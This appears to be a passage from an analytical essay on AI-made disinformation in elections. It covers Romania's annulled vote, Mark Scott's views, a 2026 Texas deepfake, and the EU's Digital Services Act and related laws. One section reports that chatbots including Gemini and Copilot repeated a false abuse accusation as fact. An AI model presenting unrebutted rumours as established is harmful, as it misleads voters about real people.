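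Very little of this requires generative AI. The influencers were real people with their own followers. Whoever ran the coordinated accounts could have used AI to write comments, but networks of fake accounts existed long before ChatGPT. TikTok's recommender system, which showed people Georgescu's videos, is AI in a broad sense, but it ranks videos and doesn't make them. The court's reference to artificial intelligence could cover a system like that as well as deepfakes. The Oxford account does mention deepfakes, alongside conspiracy theories and a large volume of short videos, but gives no figure for how many people saw them. Even Madalina Botan, the Bucharest professor whom Myers and Thompson quote on the operation's sophistication, was struck by how quickly its content went viral, which concerns how the content was distributed.

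The online campaign may well have won Georgescu many votes, but there is little evidence that AI-made content did so. His result differed from his polling by far more than ordinary sampling error. ZNetwork argues that the whole operation was too small to matter, since the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, spent €11 million on his own campaign, but spending is a poor guide to reach when a recommender system can provide a huge audience for free. AI was "decisive" mainly in the sense that the judges gave it as one of their reasons for cancelling the vote.

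The new election in May 2025 brought another wave of manipulated content, including a fake video in which Trump seemed to criticise Romania's leaders. TikTok said it had removed more than 7,300 posts in the two weeks before the second round. Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, beat the nationalist George Simion. The authorities had barred Georgescu from running, so the result doesn't show how he would have done.

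### Scott's case against domestic actors

In *The Fake News Factory* in July 2025, Scott argued that social media had split into small communities, spread across fringe platforms and niche podcasts, whose members rarely meet people they disagree with. They trust insiders and quickly notice impostors. Covert foreign campaigns don't know a group's slang and have no personal ties or record in it, so he thought they were now "almost certainly doomed to fail". Only two years earlier, he wrote, Russia could flood platforms with its messages and get a significant response.

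Domestic actors don't have this problem, and Scott held them responsible for most of the harm. They can also now buy tools that once required a state's resources. It is easy to hire a bot farm in Bangladesh or a "dark arts" public relations firm in the Philippines online, and AI has cut the cost of producing falsehoods to almost nothing. Many of the buyers don't care about politics. Scott thought that most attacks in 2025, by volume, came from people trying to steal money.

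The British and American findings fit this quite well, since members of the public made most of Britain's viral fakes and prominent Americans spread the Harris parody. The IPIE data are less helpful because 46 percent of the incidents had no known source. Candidates and parties produced at least 25 percent and foreign actors at least 20 percent, but the foreign share could be as high as about two-thirds.

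Cheap AI also helps foreign campaigns. Isabelle Frances-Wright of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, told the New York Times that campaigns used to choose between the quality of human trolls and the scale of bots, and "now you can have both". AI can fix the stilted language that used to expose foreign accounts. The strongest part of Scott's argument is that AI can't so easily give those accounts years of standing in a community.

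Scott did allow that one foreign tactic still works, namely using bots and AI tools to boost local influencers who already agree with Moscow. This makes his claim harder to test, because if Russia did help Georgescu through Romanian influencers, the case counts as a foreign success or as domestic harm depending on whether it is classified by who funded the messages or who posted them. Scott called his account "my own imagining" of how the online world works, and said it would remain incomplete "at best" until platforms opened their systems to independent scrutiny.

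### James Talarico and the 2026 midterms

Both halves of Scott's argument came up in the 2026 Texas Senate race. In March the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for Senate races, published an AI-made video of the Democrat James Talarico. A realistic copy of him read out his old tweets for more than a minute, with a small label marking it as AI-generated, according to *85% of Americans Fear AI and Deepfakes* (2026), a post on the blog Peak of Trending that credits CNN. A domestic actor was using cheap AI quite openly, much as Scott had described.

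The October video that falsely accused Talarico of misconduct drew more than 850,000 viewers in its first day, before X suspended the account that had posted it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the network analysis company Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, the Russian operation that had targeted Moldova's 2025 election. The group had spread a similar false accusation in 2024 against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president.

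The next morning NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked several chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of abuse. Gemini and Copilot answered as if the accusation were real. So did the AI Overview that Google shows above its search results, which cited unrelated sources. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's account, attributes this to a "data void", meaning that the claim was already online but no reliable outlet had yet published a rebuttal for the systems to find. She thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited by accident, without targeting chatbots.

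Scott's theory does not account for false claims that reach people through chatbots. He expected foreign campaigns to fail because communities recognise outsiders, but a person who asks Gemini about a rumour gets the claim from a product she may use every day, without the odd phrasing or missing history that would make her suspicious of an outsider. Hendrix (2026) points out in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that millions of people now use chatbots to look up election information. In November 2025, CETaS's *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) listed attacks that feed false material to chatbots among the new threats to elections.

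Still, the episode doesn't show that Scott was wrong about election results. NewsGuard tested how the chatbots would answer but didn't measure how many Texans asked them, and the 850,000 viewers could have been anywhere. Brandt published her account on the evening before election day, too early to know whether the video had lost Talarico any votes.

It has also become harder to find out whether AI changed a result. The Trump administration has cut staff and closed centres that tracked foreign influence operations, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026). In 2024, federal agencies publicly warned voters about such operations. Scott predicted in January 2026 that AI would probably not skew any election that year, but he is not known to have commented on the Talarico video or the midterm results.

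## How platforms and regulators responded, and Scott's criticism

During the 2024 campaigns, companies wrote most of the rules on political deepfakes themselves. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) had only just taken full effect, and the main duties in Britain's Online Safety Act did not yet apply.

### Company promises in 2024

For Bots and Ballots, Scott and Hanne Cokelaere reviewed the public statements, technical specifications and terms and conditions of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and OpenAI to identify each company's main message. Alphabet tailored its message to its audience, stressing safety to policymakers, inclusivity to civil society groups and innovation to potential customers. Amazon mostly promoted AI for business products, while Meta focused on its open-source approach and OpenAI focused on safety, in rather technical language. Protecting elections "did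 not play a central role" in these statements, as Robertson quotes the analysis.

All four companies had made public promises about elections, though such statements are only a rough guide to what companies do. In February 2024 they were among 20 companies that signed the AI Elections Accord, a set of eight voluntary commitments on deceptive AI content. Google and Meta already required political advertisers to disclose realistic AI-made material, and Meta began labelling AI images and video more widely that spring. OpenAI barred people from using its tools for political campaigning or to build chatbots that impersonate candidates.

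It is hard to tell how well the companies kept these promises. The Brennan Center assessed the accord using the companies' own reports, and gave the same rating to a broken commitment as to one a company had said nothing about. Almost two-thirds of those ratings went to companies that had filed no report. This is a poor record on transparency, but it doesn't show that the companies did nothing. After the American election, Meta's Nick Clegg described an industry-wide effort to prevent malicious uses of AI, according to Seed Daily. The small number of viral fakes is consistent with his account, but also with the possibility that few people wanted to make them.

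Outside groups had asked for much more than AI rules. *Democracy Deferred* (Benavidez and González, 2024) describes how more than 200 organisations, researchers and journalists urged 12 platforms in April 2024 to do more to protect elections. In the weeks before the American vote, the campaign group Issue One counted over 30 broken promises by Meta, YouTube, X and TikTok. A prominent example in its report, *Big Tech's Backtrack*, is Facebook's automatic creation of pages for militia groups, which did not involve deepfakes.

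Companies can also drop voluntary measures when the politics change. In January 2025 Meta announced it would abandon fact-checking in the United States and cut back its moderation of misinformation. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, accused foreign governments of censorship and promised to work with President Trump against them, according to the Press Council's *Missteps and opportunity*.

### What the two laws require

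The DSA's strictest duties apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates and supervises these services. Each company must assess how its service could contribute to certain "systemic risks", including harm to elections and public debate, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Independent auditors check its compliance. The company must also tell users why it removed their posts, let them appeal, and open some of its data to researchers.

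If the Commission suspects a breach, it can demand information and open formal proceedings. It may then publish preliminary findings, which the company can contest. The Commission can accept binding commitments from the company or, if it confirms a breach, fine the company up to 6 percent of global turnover.

Suppose a fake recording of a candidate taking a bribe appears on TikTok two days before an EU country votes. If the recording breaks that country's law, such as its law on defamation, anyone can report it and TikTok must decide what to do. If it is false but legal, TikTok applies its own rules. The DSA does not make the recording illegal just because it is false, as Scott pointed out in *Postcard from Brussels* in March 2026. But the Commission can examine whether TikTok had prepared for the risk of people using its service this way.

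Britain's Online Safety Act focuses on crime and protecting children. Services must assess and reduce the risk that users will come across illegal content, and remove such content when they learn of it. Ofcom can fine them up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue. These duties cover a political falsehood mainly when it is part of an offence, such as interfering on behalf of a foreign state or knowingly sending a false message to cause harm. Someone who posts a fake of Keir Starmer as a joke would usually commit neither offence.

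### "A 2020 war"

Scott had doubts about the DSA before its first big test, the 2024 European election. *The EU's online content rulebook isn't ready for primetime* (Scott, 2024), an article for POLITICO, raised concerns about rivalries inside the EU and a shortage of resources. In *The Fake News Factory* in July 2025, Scott, by then an adviser to Ofcom, wrote that the Commission and Ofcom were doing their best but "fighting a 2020 war". He thought they were preparing for older threats while cheap AI tools, domestic influencers and small online communities changed how falsehoods spread. He added that both regulators were still hiring and learning their new powers, and that nobody would know for at least five years how well they had done.

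The DSA's 45-million-user threshold gives his criticism some support. If people are moving to fringe platforms, the strictest rules will miss many of the places where they now talk about politics. Telegram, where the fake footage about Moldova's rose hips first appeared, was still not on the European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* (very large online platforms and search engines) in November 2026.

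But older threats persist on the large platforms the DSA was written for. Russia's Storm-1516, for example, found a large audience on X before Moldova's 2025 election. The Commission has also started to catch up with chatbots. In January 2026 it opened an investigation that covers Grok, X's chatbot, and in August it designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which brings the chatbot under the DSA's strictest rules.

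Scott's harshest criticism was of Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. He called it "the biggest error" that she had presented the DSA almost entirely as a way to fight Russian interference, and said she had done so mainly to secure a second term. Scott gives no evidence for that motive in the newsletter. The motive also can't fully explain why she kept describing the law this way, since the European Parliament had re-elected her in July 2024, months before the crisis in Romania.

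### The Commission's case over Romania

On 5 December 2024, the day before Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the presidential election, the European Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data on election risks. It opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December. In *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024), von der Leyen cited "serious indications that foreign actors interfered" through the platform and said the EU had to act "swiftly and firmly".

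The legal case is narrower than her statement. The Commission is investigating whether TikTok properly managed the risks from coordinated or automated accounts manipulating its recommender system and from its policies on paid political content. It is also examining whether TikTok took account of the regional and linguistic features of national elections. To win, the Commission doesn't have to prove that Russia ran the campaign for Călin Georgescu or that the campaign changed the result. The published grounds don't mention deepfakes.

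Scott is right that von der Leyen's rhetoric made the law sound like a weapon against Moscow, but he goes too far in saying that these laws "are not about Russian disinformation". A company that must assess risks to elections can hardly leave out a foreign state trying to exploit its recommender system. Tech Policy Press' *Europe Fined X, But It's Still Avoiding the Real Threat to Democracy* argues almost the opposite of Scott's view, that election interference through algorithms is exactly the kind of systemic risk the DSA covers.

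Scott's objection to how politicians used the law in Romania is more convincing. In *Platform governance* (Scott, 2025), he described an "often kneejerk reaction by politicians", who wanted the rules to do things they weren't designed to do. The DSA can make a platform reduce risks over time, but it is a poor emergency tool for the last days of a campaign. Before the annulment, 21 Romanian civil society organisations had criticised TikTok, the Commission and the national regulator for not engaging with platforms early or openly enough. They also objected to the Romanian authorities' haphazard efforts to restrict online speech. The DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections* reports their letter but says it is too early to conclude that the DSA failed.

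Almost two years later, the Commission still hadn't reached a decision, and the DSA sets no deadline for finishing a case. On 8 October 2026 the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was seeking a large amount of information and evidence from TikTok, and that other European elections could supply more. He said the aim was to ensure that results reflected only the voters' choice, not to decide who should win. DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) also reports TikTok's statement that it removed six covert influence networks aimed at Romanians in 2024. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that the Commission issued new preliminary findings against TikTok on 6 November, but these concerned the "rabbit hole effect" of its feed.

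By February 2026, Scott was putting more of the blame on Europe's own governments. He called the DSA's implementation "half-baked" in *The EU's Online Safety Moonshot Is Losing Altitude* (Scott, 2026), partly because Poland, the Czech Republic and France had been slow to give their national regulators the power to act. He also struggled to name any meaningful improvement for ordinary users. In March, after two weeks of conversations in Brussels, he reported that officials were moving away from tough enforcement on disinformation and platform design. He thought that American pressure had contributed but that the main cause was a centre-right majority that wanted less regulation.

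The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million. Larger fines followed in 2026, of €200 million for Temu in May and €550 million for AliExpress in July. But both are Chinese-owned shopping sites, where election interference is not the main concern. Scott had already noted in February that the Commission had publicly criticised more Chinese companies than larger American ones. By early November, the Commission had still not fined Meta or Google under the DSA.

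### The censorship dispute

The Trump administration says that European online safety laws censor Americans and discriminate against American companies. Scott predicted in June 2025 that X would be fined by September and that Washington would protest, but the fine came three months later than he expected. The day after the fine, Elon Musk called for the EU to be abolished, according to Hendrix (2025) in *Unpacking the Politics of the EU's €120M Fine of Musk's X*. The United States then barred the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and four members of groups that combat hate speech from entering the country, as Simpere (2026) reports in *Inside the far-right network targeting Europe's digital rules*.

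Breton gave the critics one of their best examples in August 2024. As the commissioner in charge of the DSA, he wrote to Musk before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X, and warned him about his duties under the law. Scott reported that the letter surprised many in the Commission. One official told him that "the EU is not in the business of electoral interference". The DSA gave Breton no power to stop the interview, but his letter shows how a politician can use the threat of enforcement to pressure a platform during a campaign.

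Scott rejects the charge of censorship. He describes the laws as "wonky, bureaucratic and cumbersome" rules that make companies follow their own policies against illegal content and show that they have done so. He concedes that companies made moderation decisions during the pandemic with imperfect facts, and unfairly removed some posts or showed them to fewer people. But he found no evidence of mass censorship, even after repeated reports by a committee of the US House of Representatives, and said he would be the first to publicise such evidence if it existed.

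Some people with their own doubts about the law agree with him. In *Europe's Internet Law Is a Rorschach Test*, the disinformation researcher DiResta (2025) objects to parts of the DSA but considers calling it censorship a far-right political tactic. EU Law Analysis (2025) responds to the related complaint that the DSA is undemocratic by pointing out that every member state and a large majority of the European Parliament supported it. That support doesn't settle the dispute, because a democratic majority can still restrict speech too much.

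Scott's description of the law also leaves out the duty to reduce systemic risks, which requires a company to deal with risks to elections whatever its terms of service say. If the DSA only made companies keep their own rules, Meta could escape most of its duties by deleting those rules. But the duty also gives the critics a better argument than the one Scott answers, because a company that could be fined 6 percent of its turnover may remove legal posts to be safe, even if no official asks it to. Appeals help users whose posts are removed, but they don't show the public how often companies remove legal political speech by mistake.

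### Why Scott puts data first

Scott thinks disputes like this one can't be settled without data from the platforms. In *The Next Step in Social Media Data Access*, which Tech Policy Press published in March 2025, he argued that the lack of data is a problem both for people who think platforms censor too much and for those who think they allow too much harm. That October, in *The Case for Supporting Social Media Data Access* (Scott, 2025), he drew a comparison with medicine, where a doctor must identify symptoms before making a diagnosis. He also called policymakers' "fixation on AI" a mistake because it took attention and money away from social media.

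His argument fits the evidence on AI and elections well. With platform data and careful privacy protections, researchers could compare people who saw a fake with people who didn't, a comparison missing in 2024. They could also see whether people found the fake through a recommender system or their own search. Access to this data is necessary but not enough, because researchers would still need surveys or voting records to find out whether the fake changed anyone's behaviour.

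The DSA gives researchers two kinds of access to platform data. Non-commercial researchers who meet certain conditions can ask for public data, such as posts and the number of people who liked or shared them. Researchers at recognised institutions can also apply for non-public data, such as how individuals use a service, if they study systemic risks in the EU and can protect people's privacy. Access to non-public data became available only in late 2025.

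In practice, the platforms have made it difficult for researchers to get data. *In Critical Condition* (Scott and Seiling, 2025) found that X's application form had 11 required fields, while Meta's had 53 questions, including the applicant's date of birth. X's terms forbade "monitoring" of "sensitive events", which could plausibly include an election. Most decisions took one or two months, and some took more than 200 days, so a researcher who applied when a campaign began could easily still be waiting on election day. Some researchers who got access received incomplete or inaccurate data, and the platforms' terms forbade them to collect the data independently.

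The European Commission has taken Scott's complaint about researchers' access more seriously than some of his others. By October 2025 it had issued preliminary findings on access against four platforms, according to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta breach their transparency obligations*. It fined X partly for obstructing researchers, and in July 2026 it accepted an action plan from the company. Britain has legislated for a similar system, but Scott and Seiling did not expect it to start before 2027.

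Even a well-run European system would leave out many of the countries Scott reported on in 2024. South Africa and Pakistan, for example, can't rely on the DSA to show what happened in their elections. In an essay summarised in the 2026 *Letter from the Editor* of a political communication newsletter, Santini and colleagues wrote that companies increasingly comply only where they have to, and that researchers in the EU and Britain get better access than those in poorer countries.

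Scott has a professional interest in this cause. He joined a year-long taskforce on Britain's data access rules and was the first-named author of *Building Capacity for Data Access, Analysis + Accountability* (Scott, Stockmann and colleagues, 2025). In the report, he and his colleagues drew on workshops with more than 120 experts and asked public and private funders for support. The shared infrastructure they propose would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year on its own. It would replace tools such as CrowdTangle, which researchers used to follow public Facebook posts until Meta closed it in 2024. They also want funding for data security training, to avoid another scandal like Cambridge Analytica, in which a political consultancy misused Facebook users' data.

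### Labels and deepfake laws

Scott is not known to have commented on the EU's labelling rules for AI content or on American states' deepfake laws, although both deal with AI fakes more directly than the DSA does.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark their output so that software can recognise it. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must also disclose that it is artificial, with a lighter duty for obvious satire and art. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to add the marks. The disclosure duty doesn't cover personal use, so a similar rule in Britain would have missed many of the viral fakes of 2024, which mostly came from members of the public. Foreign forgers are also unlikely to label their fakes voluntarily.

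By the end of 2025, more than half of American states had laws on political deepfakes. These typically require a disclaimer or restrict deceptive fakes before an election, and some have faced constitutional challenges. California passed two such laws in September 2024, after Governor Gavin Newsom objected to the parody video of Kamala Harris that Musk had reposted. Christopher Kohls, who made the parody, sued, and a federal judge struck down both laws in August 2025. One would have required large platforms to block or label deceptive election fakes, which conflicted with the federal law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts. The other restricted the people who distribute such fakes, and the judge found that it violated the First Amendment.

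A law that only requires a label is easier to defend in court, but it may achieve little. The Republicans' AI video of James Talarico, for example, already had a label.
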